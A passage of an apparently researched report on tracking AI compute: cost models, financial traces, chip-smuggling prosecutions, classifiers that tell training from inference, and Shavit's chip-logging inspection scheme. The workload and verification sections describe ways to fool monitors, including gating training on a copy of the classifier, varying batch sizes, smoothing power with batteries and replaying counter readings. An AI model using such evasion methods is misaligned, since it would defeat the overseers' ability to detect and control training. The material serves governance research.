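ChinaTalk estimates the total compute available to China at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. A second ChinaTalk article started from the needs of Chinese AI models and reached almost the same number, but ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude. It raised its estimate for smuggled chips in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single smuggling case. The Federal Reserve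 (2026) treated Epoch AI's figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because China discloses so little about its computing infrastructure.

### What a cluster costs

Buying the chips for a frontier cluster takes enough money to leave a financial trace. In Epoch AI's cost model, each gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. At that rate, the example cluster would need about $5.5 billion of computing equipment and $2.5 billion of construction.

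The model uses the same cost figures for every site. Epoch AI justifies this by noting that AI chips have cost about the same per watt from one generation to the next, but real costs vary with the hardware, the local labour market and the buyer's bargaining power. The model's cost estimate also isn't independent evidence about a site whose power was estimated from satellite images. Epoch AI lists a capital cost of $6.4 billion for Huawei's Horinger campus, which is what 170 megawatts would cost at the standard rate, whatever Huawei paid.

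The model is more useful for estimating a data centre's power from its cost than the reverse. An investigator who finds that a company has spent $8 billion on an AI data centre can infer that the site will have roughly 200 megawatts of IT power, perhaps before any cooling equipment is visible.

CoreWeave's plans provide a rough check on Epoch AI's figure. The company told investors that it would spend $30 to $35 billion in 2026 and add about 850 megawatts of capacity. That works out at $35 to $41 billion per gigawatt, a range that includes Epoch AI's figure. The comparison is imperfect because CoreWeave rents much of its data-centre space and pays for some equipment in a different year from when it comes into use.

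### What company accounts have disclosed

Before CoreWeave sold shares to the public in 2025, it had to file a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The prospectus reported 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. From these numbers, Epoch AI calculated that each chip added in 2024 used 1,472 watts. This is typical of an H100 with its share of the server and network, so the filing helped to identify the type of chip as well as the number.

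After that, CoreWeave reported only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI combined this with Nvidia's sales mix and estimated that CoreWeave had 497,000 GPUs in service. It then checked the estimate against the company's revenue. At rental prices of $2 an hour for older chips and $3 for newer ones, with 80% of the fleet in use, CoreWeave would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion it reported.

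Oracle owns the chips at Stargate Abilene, and its accounts show signs of the purchase. Its capital spending rose from about $11 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. Oracle told investors that the "vast majority" paid for computing equipment, because it leases its data centres. An analyst could have concluded from this alone that Oracle was buying AI chips on a very large scale, but could not have learned where it was putting them.

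The accounts also help to correct press reports. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for Abilene. Epoch AI objected that servers with that many chips would cost only about $20 billion and that Oracle's total spending was too low for a $40 billion purchase at one site. It suggested that the $40 billion included an expansion or other equipment. The cost model supports the lower number. Eight buildings with 103 megawatts each would need about $21 billion of computing equipment, and the whole campus would cost about $31 billion.

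Suppliers' accounts can reveal spending that a buyer does not disclose. Google does not report how much it spends on its own AI chips, but Epoch AI estimated $12 to $13 billion for 2025 from Broadcom's disclosures. Purchase commitments show spending plans earlier, since companies sign them before delivery. Anthropic disclosed $895 billion in commitments in its amended prospectus. This shows investors its computing plans years ahead, although the total does not identify individual buildings.

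Loans and outside investors create further records. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana and some of xAI's sites have, or will have, several owners, often through a special purpose vehicle (a company that exists only to hold one project). Some owners also borrow against their chips or data centres. A lender that accepts chips as collateral has a strong reason to know how many there are and where the borrower keeps them, so its files are a better record than the borrower's public accounts. However, a regulator would need legal power to see those files.

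### What hides the trail

Large companies can conceal a project within their normal spending. Microsoft's capital spending in 2025 was about $110 billion and Meta's was $72 billion, so the $8 billion example cluster would have taken 7% of Microsoft's budget or 11% of Meta's. Neither company reports its AI spending separately. Amazon's accounts are even harder to interpret because they include warehouses for its retail business. The same purchase by a company that had never bought AI chips before would attract far more attention.

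Special purpose vehicles have legitimate uses, such as sharing risk among investors, but a company with an unfamiliar name can also hide the real buyer. Investigators can sometimes trace who owns such a company. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) describes how the research organisation C4ADS combined corporate, trade and Chinese government records to map the ownership structure behind a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips. The work required specialists and depended on countries making company and trade records available.

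Confidentiality between a data centre's owner and its tenant is harder to overcome. The owner may appear in permits and loan documents while its contract with the AI developer stays secret. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves firms with headquarters in China, and none would answer. Without their records, an outsider can trace the money to a cloud company but not to its customers.

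State funding removes some of the most useful documents, because a government that pays for a cluster from its own budget needs no prospectus, bond or bank loan and can classify the spending. But public bodies that buy equipment openly often have to invite bids. ChinaTalk used tender documents in estimating how much compute Chinese companies use abroad, and Kondi relied partly on Chinese government records to find universities that had acquired restricted chips. State-funded clusters are therefore hard to trace mainly when the state keeps the project secret.

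### Watching payments as banks do

Some researchers have proposed using financial intelligence to find hidden purchases of compute, following the example of the system against money laundering. Banks in most countries must verify who their customers are, look for unusual payments and report suspicious ones to a government agency. The agency can then connect reports from different banks, each of which sees only part of the scheme.

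For AI chips, such a system might look for a new company with no trading history that pays a server maker hundreds of millions of dollars, or for several companies with the same owner, each placing a smaller order. Payments to power-equipment suppliers and builders could be further evidence. The method would suit a market with few manufacturers, because the bank would have a short list of sellers to watch for. Resellers would make it harder, since a payment to a general electronics distributor could be for many other products.

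Proposals for using financial intelligence are not well developed. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed plans for enforcing international AI agreements and found it in only two, those by Wasil and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart. Seven of the eight include a registry of chip locations. To prevent secret purchases, Koopmanschap and Barten themselves rely on tracking chips, restricting their transfer and controlling the factories that make them. The set of measures they consider technically sufficient does not include monitoring payments.

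A working system would need a reporting threshold, which the cost figures suggest would be hard to choose. The equipment for the example frontier cluster costs $5.5 billion, and few buyers could explain that much spending as anything else. The equipment for the 2,100 chips that could train the trillion-parameter model costs about $80 million. Renting those chips for 100 days costs $10 million, an ordinary payment for a medium-sized company. A threshold low enough to catch that payment would also produce many reports about other businesses. And a government building a secret cluster could pay through a bank it controls, which would have no reason to report anything to foreigners.

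### The price of one server

Renting the eight-chip server that can run the trillion-parameter model costs about $11,500 a month. Renting out one such server for all of 2025 would have earned CoreWeave $140,000, about 1/36,000 of its revenue. No one could detect that customer from CoreWeave's accounts or Nvidia's.

A small fleet costs little by the standards of corporate computing. The 50 servers that could run ten thousand agents would rent for about $7 million a year, or $70 million if the agents needed ten times the hardware. An operator could divide that spending among several cloud companies. Each company's billing data would be the best financial record of such a customer. It shows who paid and for how many hours, but not which model the customer was running. If someone downloads a smaller model and runs it on a home computer, the only financial record is the purchase of a gaming graphics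 card.

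## What chip-smuggling cases show

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and sending them there without a licence is a crime. Smugglers therefore try to hide chips that the manufacturer has already counted, which the companies in the previous sections had no reason to do. Court cases against smugglers show how far investigators can trace a chip when its buyer wants to hide it.

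### The Supermicro case

The largest case involves the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The allegations come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

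Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States and delivered them through Taiwan. The company then allegedly had them repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent to China. It bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, but prosecutors have given a figure for the diversion only between late April and mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million of servers were diverted.

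Supermicro's own compliance staff had doubts about the buyer. As the orders grew, they put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space for its servers.

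During an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly presented thousands of non-working replicas in the buyer's warehouse. Sun and another broker allegedly relabelled some of the replicas before a Commerce Department inspection in December. The real servers had already gone to China.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, and the court will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Chang had not appeared in court by October. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

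On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth person, the Chinese businessman Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the conspirators diverted servers partly for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and its customers. Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide who the orders were for, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Megaspeed is not a defendant and had earlier denied wrongdoing.

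### The records behind the charges

Investigators reconstructed the alleged scheme in detail, mostly from records its participants created. Purchase orders and payments through New York banks showed how much the buyer had spent. In encrypted messages, the participants discussed how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to deceive the compliance staff. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and the other broker preparing the replicas. The attempts to hide the servers also produced evidence, including the false leases and the replicas.

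This supports the claim that outsiders can find traces of large installations, but only if they can obtain private messages and bank records, as investigators can. An outside researcher reading Supermicro's accounts would have seen an ordinary sale to a customer in Southeast Asia.

The evidence also came together slowly. About ten months passed between the $510 million diversion and the first charges, enough time for three 100-day training runs. Court records can prove that chips went missing, but an authority trying to stop a training run would need to know much sooner.

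### Why serial numbers and visits were not enough

A serial number on a label identifies a server only if nobody has moved the label, and an inspector who compares labels with an invoice cannot tell whether the servers contain working chips. The number of machines makes a closer look difficult. One inspection in the American cases involved 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

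Inspectors would need to test only a sample of the servers. In a warehouse that held only replicas, one test would be enough. If one server in ten were a replica, switching on 29 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Electricity records would have been a better check than leases. Epoch AI's cost model implies that $2.5 billion of servers would draw about 96 megawatts when running, which a utility would notice. If that load were missing, a buyer could say that the servers were waiting for installation, but this explanation would become less believable each month because idle AI chips lose value quickly.

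Even a thorough visit confirms only where the servers are on that day. The section "Laws and bills on reporting and tracking compute" covers the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress offered as the remedy.

### When the sellers' checks worked

In another case, sellers stopped the chips from leaving. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers costing about $170 million, supposedly for a company in Thailand. Six hundred of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. One of the three defendants had certified that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 transferred more than $20 million as part payment.

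The server company became suspicious that month, when the buyer's representative asked it to add two people to an email thread. One of them had a company based in China, and nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. The chip manufacturer then could not verify the Thai end user, and the sale fell through. In April the group placed a second order, for 500 servers, in the name of another Thai company, and that sale also fell through.

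Prosecutors filed criminal complaints against the three in March 2026. As of May, prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026).

Like Supermicro's compliance staff, these sellers tried to establish whether the customer really intended to use the servers. Their checks succeeded partly because the buyers were careless and partly because, as far as the complaints show, nobody working for the sellers was helping the buyers. Prosecutors say that a Supermicro co-founder was among the people undermining the checks there. A tracking system that relies on the seller's diligence is therefore weakest when senior staff want the sale to go through.

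Refusing a sale also doesn't stop the buyer from trying elsewhere. The defendants in the Thailand case made their second attempt within months, and a more careful group might have succeeded with a different seller. A shared register of refused customers would help, since each seller otherwise knows only about its own orders.

### Smaller shipments that got through

The other cases involve smaller quantities, some of which reached China. In November 2025 federal authorities arrested four men over a scheme centred on a Florida company that presented itself as an estate agency but had never handled a property sale. The group allegedly sent 400 Nvidia A100s, an older AI chip, to China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025 (Gerut, *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*, 2025). Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, which contained ten supercomputers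 with H100s and 50 separate H200s. At least one defendant, a Tampa man, has since pleaded guilty to export violations (Axelbank, *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips*, 8 December 2026).

In December 2025 the U.S. government announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of a smuggling network that included a Texas company, Hao Global. The company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty in October. They admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The local news site Covering Katy reports that Hsu and the company paid $53 million and that prosecutors think only about $50 million of chips reached China. The authorities also seized chips worth around $50 million, according to The Washington Times (2025).

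Two other businessmen, Fanyue "Tom" Gong and Benlin Yuan, face conspiracy charges in the same operation, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025). The Wire China reports that both have pleaded not guilty.

In the newest of the large cases, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company in October 2026. They allege that the owner helped smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. The alleged route ran through Malaysia and Singapore. All five cases involve Southeast Asia, so an authority with limited staff could concentrate its checks there, at least until smugglers changed their routes.

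### How far Nvidia could follow its chips

Nvidia knows how many chips it sells and to whom, so it should be better placed than any outside researcher to say where they are. On 3 December 2026, under questioning by the Senate Banking Committee, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had long denied the smuggling and had never before acknowledged it publicly, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

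Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but he gave no number, according to *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he added that no company alone can stop smuggling and that Nvidia had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect it.

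Huang had a legal and commercial interest in describing the problem as too complex for Nvidia to solve. But Megaspeed's history, which McGuire recounts partly from reporting by The New York Times, suggests that Nvidia missed warnings and really did have a limited view.

Megaspeed showed warning signs early. It became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a new Singapore company took ownership of it and about three weeks after the US government had barred sales to companies headquartered in China. It had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. It then raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. A bank checking for new companies with no trading history that make enormous chip purchases, the pattern described in "Counting chips and following the money", would have found Megaspeed.

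Later events showed the limits of what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed. Huang testified that he learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. A manufacturer can refuse to sell to a buyer but may be unable to stop its own customers from supplying that buyer.

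Huang said in a written statement that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Five days after the hearing, prosecutors alleged that Megaspeed had helped divert chips there, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US accuses Chinese businessman of diverting Nvidia chips to China via Megaspeed*. Nvidia has delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export-control violations.

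### How many chips smugglers have moved

Without a figure from Nvidia, researchers have to estimate the total. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk estimates 312,000 for 2025 alone, a figure it raised by 30% after news of one case. An estimate that depends so much on which schemes have become public could still be far off.

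For a rough comparison, the table converts the value of each shipment in the prosecutions into H100s using Epoch AI's cost model. The model implies a cost of about $38,000 per chip, including its share of the server and network. For the Florida case, the table instead counts each A100 as about a third of an H100.

| Shipment | Value | Approximate H100s | Share of the example frontier cluster | Legal standing |
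|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, all sales to the buyer | $2.5 billion | 66,000 | 46% | Alleged; one guilty plea |
| Supermicro, late April to mid-May 2025 | $510 million | 13,500 | 9% | Alleged; one guilty plea |
| California | $300 million | 7,900 | 5% | Alleged |
| Gatekeeper, chips that reached China | $50 million | 1,300 | 1% | Prosecutors' estimate; two guilty pleas |
| Florida, 400 A100s | Under $4 million | 130 | 0.1% | At least one guilty plea |
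| Thailand | None delivered | 0 | 0% | Alleged attempt |

The first row overstates the diversion if some of the servers stayed in Southeast Asia. It could also understate the computing power, because some of the servers contained B200s, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. If the buyer had spent all $2.5 billion on Blackwell GPUs, it would have received about 46,000 of them. The example frontier run needs only 29,000 when it uses 8-bit numbers, so the sales through this one customer may have included enough computing power for a frontier training run.

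Together, the cases account for between 3% and 20% of Epoch AI's estimate. The low figure counts only the shipments that prosecutors specifically say reached China, while the high figure counts every Supermicro sale and assumes they involved the newest chips. Either most smuggling has not led to a public case or the estimate is too high, and the court records are not enough to tell which.

Court cases are also an unrepresentative sample. They include only schemes that investigators discovered, and mostly ones with defendants, sellers or banks within reach of American law. Some of the defendants wrote incriminating messages to one another, so more careful smugglers are probably under-represented. The number of cases also depends on the number of investigators. According to Gerut, the Trump administration has asked for funding that would double the export-control workforce in 2027, which could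 produce more prosecutions even if smuggling declined. The rules change as well. H200s were among the chips in the Supermicro and Gatekeeper cases, but in January 2026 the administration loosened its policy to let Nvidia sell them to China, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is more than four times what the example frontier run needs, but smuggled chips go to many different buyers. Smuggling hides chips from the seller's records, but a developer who gathered enough of them in one place for that run would still need as large a data centre, with the same power supply and cooling, as any other developer. Cottier and Bye's search of China found only three sites, including Horinger, likely to hold about 80,000 H100-equivalents or more. Many of the smuggled chips are therefore probably in smaller installations, or in large ones that researchers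 already know about but cannot see inside.

Smaller installations are enough for other purposes. The servers that allegedly went to China in those few weeks of 2025 would hold more than six times as many chips as the 2,100 H100s that could train the trillion-parameter model in 100 days. The 400 A100s from Florida would fill 50 servers, and the same number of servers with faster H100s could run ten thousand agents. The Florida scheme was the smallest of the five and involved about $4 million of equipment. A single server that can run the trillion-parameter model costs less than a tenth of that.

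## Monitoring what a data centre's chips are doing

After finding a data centre, inspectors still have to determine whether its chips are training a model or running one. The same chips can do both, so inspectors have to judge from the chips' activity.

Running a finished model takes only a forward pass through its weights. Training adds a backward pass, which traces the errors to individual weights, and an optimiser update, which changes them. The chips repeat these three steps throughout the run, so training differs from running a model in several ways.

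| | Training | Running a model for customers | What blurs the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between chips | Regular exchanges across the whole cluster | Mostly among the few chips that hold one copy | Training methods that exchange data rarely |
| Traffic with the outside | Little | A steady flow of questions and answers | A company that uses its model only internally |
| Memory | Weights, proposed changes and a record of how each weight is changing | Weights and the text in progress | Training that changes only a few weights |
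| Timing | All chips repeat the same cycle, about once a second | Each copy works at its own pace | Large batches of similar questions |
| Duration | Days to months near full power | Indefinite, with daily and weekly rhythms | Training scheduled around customer demand |

The figures for duration come from *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a research review. Location can be another clue, because companies want running models near their users (*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, 2026).

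### Experiments in telling the two apart

Workload classification means inferring from measurements what chips are doing. Ansari reports in the hardware survey that earlier classifiers, trained on records from an MIT computing cluster, identified AI training with 95% accuracy. However, nobody had tried to fool those classifiers. Three studies from 2026 included attempts to disguise the workload, and each took measurements at a different distance from the chip.

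*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power draw, temperature and memory in use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses a current probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre.

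| | Built-in counters | Probe on the chip's power cables | Meter on the building's supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | 2 or more |
| Data | 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia models, with up to eight chips each | 930 five-second recordings from one chip, plus 680 of disguised training | Simulated power traces |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy over all runs | 97% accuracy on AI models new to the classifier | At least 96% of undisguised training found, with 1% false alarms |
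| Hardest disguise | 43–87% detected when new to the classifier | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 27% detected in five minutes, 87% in a day |

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier benefits from a physical constraint. Training a model takes more arithmetic than running it on the same text, and so uses about three times as much energy. They tested the classifier over five rounds, each time inventing ways to disguise training and then retraining the classifier to recognise them. In the last round, the evader had full knowledge of the previous classifier. One trick was to run a copy of that classifier and train only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%. Such tricks hid up to 94% of the training until the classifier was retrained again.

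The researchers detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on several chips at once, which they attribute partly to the regular traffic between the chips. This is encouraging for detecting large runs, although eight chips are far fewer than 145,000.

False alarms would be a bigger problem than the classifier's accuracy suggests. It wrongly reported training in about 3% of the 30-second windows when no training was happening. At that rate, 10,000 chips serving customers would set off about 300 false alarms every 30 seconds, so an inspector would have to look for chips that keep triggering the alarm for hours.

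The method also relies on accurate counter readings. An operator who controls the software could invent readings or replay old ones from a permitted job, so Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent this. Inspectors could avoid the problem by using their own probe, but they would need physical access to the machine. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimiser update is the clearest sign of training, because the chip waits for memory during the update and its power draw briefly dips. The four disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. The best one trained only a small add-on to the weights, which shortened the dip, and mixed this training with real inference. A detection rule based specifically on the dip still caught nearly all of these cases.

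A single meter for the whole building would be much easier to install. Kimpson and colleagues' detector looks for the training cycle that can also show up on the grid. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second slices, measures how strongly the power swings at each frequency in every slice, and searches for a strong rhythm whose frequency changes only slowly. It allows for this change because one slow or overheating chip delays all the others, and detectors that expected a fixed frequency soon lost the signal.

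Varying how many examples the chips process before each update was the only one of the eight disguises in the simulation that worked well. It doesn't slow the chips down, but the model learns less from the same data. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a small model with the most effective version, it needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. If the same were true for frontier models, the example run of 5×10^26 FLOP would cost about $1.3 billion in chip rental instead of $680 million, and would need almost twice as many chips or twice as much time. The detector would still catch 87% of such runs within a day, but nearly all of the rest would escape detection however long the inspector watched.

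Power smoothing is a bigger threat to this result. Kimpson and colleagues did not model a battery large enough to flatten the load completely. They suggest placing the meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Nvidia already builds energy storage into its racks, so the inspector would need many meters close to the chips instead of one at the edge of the site. In the simulation, making chips burn extra power during their pauses never hid a run. But operators of a real cluster have reported removing the pulse completely with software, so this finding needs testing on real equipment.

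### Reinforcement learning and long reasoning

None of the three studies included reinforcement learning, in which generating the practice attempts is itself inference. A model practising mathematics problems writes thousands of tokens before it answers, as does a model reasoning at length for a customer. The chips perform the same calculations, hold the same weights and exchange little data with the outside relative to the work they do. The main difference is that the practice answers go to a scoring program instead of a customer.

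In the closest test, Rahman and Tajdari mixed training with 2 to 20 times as much inference on the same chips. A classifier trained without examples of disguised runs detected 52% to 60% of these and similar runs. After they trained it on other disguises, it detected 87% to 100%. This suggests that a chip doing both kinds of work can be recognised.

But a developer can run generation and weight updates on different chips. A classifier would then correctly label the generating chips as doing inference, even though they are part of a training run. In the earlier estimate, generation took 57% of the chip time, so an inspector who counted only the chips adjusting weights would miss more than half of the run. An inspector might be able to identify the generating chips because they must receive new weights every so often, whereas chips that serve customers need them only when the company changes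 its model.

Inference can also be mistaken for training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that this may happen when a company runs a large batch of questions overnight, because the work may repeat the same steps very regularly. In the hardware survey, Ansari expects training and inference to become harder to tell apart as they grow more alike.

Using only a classifier, even a perfect one, an inspector could not determine how large a training run is or whether the rules allow it. Small runs may be legal on the same site, so the inspector also needs evidence about the particular model.

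### Shavit's proposal for checking training runs

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to get such evidence without making developers reveal their models or data. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) It works as follows:

1. **The chips keep a log.** At random moments, about once every ten days, software built into each chip pauses its work and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. It also records a hash of the copy, a short code that changes if the data changes at all. The developer stores the copy and cannot alter it later without the hash showing this.
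2. **The developer declares the run.** It keeps a transcript of the training: the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and complete sets of weights saved along the way. At first the inspector receives only hashes of these.
3. **Inspectors sample chips.** They choose chips at random from a register of owners, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the logs. For every logged hash, the developer must supply a transcript that accounts for it.
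4. **Inspectors rerun parts of the training.** On a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, they start from one saved set of weights, repeat the next few training steps and compare the result with the next saved set. The two should nearly match. They can't match exactly, because chips introduce tiny errors.
5. **Inspectors check the rules.** Once they trust the transcript, they can calculate how much compute the run used, check what kinds of data went into it or test the finished model.

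The chips log at random moments because a developer who knew the schedule could load false weights just before each log. The scheme depends equally on the register, because inspectors will never choose chips that are not on it, such as smuggled ones.

### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Inspectors need only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. Shavit's formula gives the number they must examine to find one with a chosen probability. For a run that lasts a year, it simplifies to:

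q = H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × m))

inspections per year = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

Here q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence, H is the compute threshold, a is the number of operations a chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days and C is the number of chips in the pool. Each chip takes f snapshots a day, inspectors look back over the last m days, and p is the probability of catching the run.

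Only snapshots from after the run passed the threshold prove a violation, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the threshold. The threshold must therefore be 2.5×10^26 FLOP to catch the example frontier run of 5×10^26 FLOP. An H100 at peak speed does 8.64×10^19 operations a day, so the second half of the run takes 2.9 million chip-days. That is about 7,900 chips for a year, or 0.08% of a pool of 10 million. Over 30 days, 95% of those chips will have taken at least one snapshot, which makes q about 0.075%. Inspectors must check about 3,100 chips a year for a 90% chance of finding one with such a snapshot.

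The table repeats the calculation for other pools and for training the trillion-parameter model, which takes 7.2×10^24 FLOP. The pool in the last row is roughly the world's AI compute at the end of 2026.

| Pool, in H100-equivalents | Inspections a year to catch the frontier run | Inspections a year to catch the trillion-parameter run |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 | 2,100 |
| 10 million | 3,100 | 212,000 |
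| 43 million | 13,100 | 913,000 |

Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, 13 inspectors worldwide could catch the frontier run, but catching the smaller run would take more than 900. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shortening a run hardly changes these numbers, because it uses more chips but leaves less time to find them. Real runs operate well below peak speed, so they need more chips than the formula assumes, which makes them easier to catch.

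So random inspection, like every other method considered so far, takes little effort to detect frontier runs and a lot to detect small ones. Its advantage is that it can detect runs that aren't in a conspicuous building. A developer who spread a frontier run over a hundred sites would face the same odds of being caught, as long as all the chips were on the register.

The weakest step is checking the transcript. Other researchers have forged records that passed an earlier version of the test, and Shavit left finding a provably secure test to future work. One defence is to make the developer commit to its data before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model produces much of the data during training. Shavit also expected to exempt some chips, because inspectors had no simple way to tell AI training from work such as climate modelling. The 2026 classifiers could help inspectors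 tell them apart.

### What engineers have built since

Parts of Shavit's scheme exist, but nobody has put them together. H100s have secret keys fixed in the hardware, run only software with a valid signature and can prove to a remote computer which software they are running. They also have counters that record the operations they perform. But in April 2026 Ansari reported that these security features did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, and that the counters were designed to find software faults, not to resist an owner who wants to cheat.

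That survey rates twenty hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud billing records, physical inspections and export controls can be deployed now. Proof of training (the core of Shavit's proposal), tamper-resistant counters and remote off-switches still need research. A system in which several governments must approve a training run before the chips will start is speculative. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. One estimate in the survey is that secure chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of them to come into use. A programme that started now would therefore finish between 2032 and 2034.

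The ratings predate the three workload studies. Those studies have begun to provide the tests against disguised workloads and the false-alarm rates that the survey found missing, but so far only on small numbers of chips and in simulation.

Monitoring may not require perfectly tamper-proof chips. Ansari argues that a state could alter individual chips in a laboratory but not thousands of them, and that inspectors could find traces of the work. A hidden flaw that a state introduced during design or manufacturing would be more serious, because every chip from that production line would have it.

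### Oversight of models in use

When a customer uses a model through its developer's online service, every request passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can identify the account, count the tokens, block a dangerous answer and suspend the customer. In the second survey, *Beyond Training*, Ansari uses the published documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon to rate twenty such mechanisms. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already sells or operates the underlying technology.

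This doesn't mean that all fifteen would satisfy a regulator. Ansari also rated each mechanism against opponents with different roles and resources:

- **A user with few resources:** thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate.
- **A user with the resources of a state:** three are adequate.
- **A state that runs the model itself:** none is adequate, three are partly effective and seventeen are inadequate.

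The last result arises because a state with its own copy of the weights and its own servers can switch off the filters and falsify the usage records. Ansari gives partial credit to secure hardware that proves which model is running, to cryptographic signatures on a model's use of software tools, and to limits on the number of requests. The credit for request limits seems generous, because a state that serves only itself would set its own limits. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, though a second person rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed on five.

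Provider records have gaps even for ordinary customers. According to the documentation in Ansari's survey, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can arrange for it to keep none of their content. Google's standard period is 90 days. An investigator who learns of misuse six months later may find that the records of the relevant requests have been deleted.

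Customer checks cover slightly more than logs do. When someone rents a cloud server and installs an open-weight model on it, the cloud company knows who is paying and for which chips, but it doesn't normally see the questions or know which model is answering them. A know-your-customer rule would help identify this person, but the developer's filters and request limits still wouldn't apply.

When someone runs the model at home, their questions never leave the computer, so no provider can log them, refuse to answer or close an account. The download may leave a record, but anyone can pass on the file afterwards. Shavit deliberately left home computers out of his proposal because enforcing rules there would mean policing how private citizens use their own machines, which he called "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Some networks split a model among many volunteers' computers. Ansari notes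 that these networks at least have an identity that a regulator could address, which a single home computer lacks.

### Privacy and individual questions

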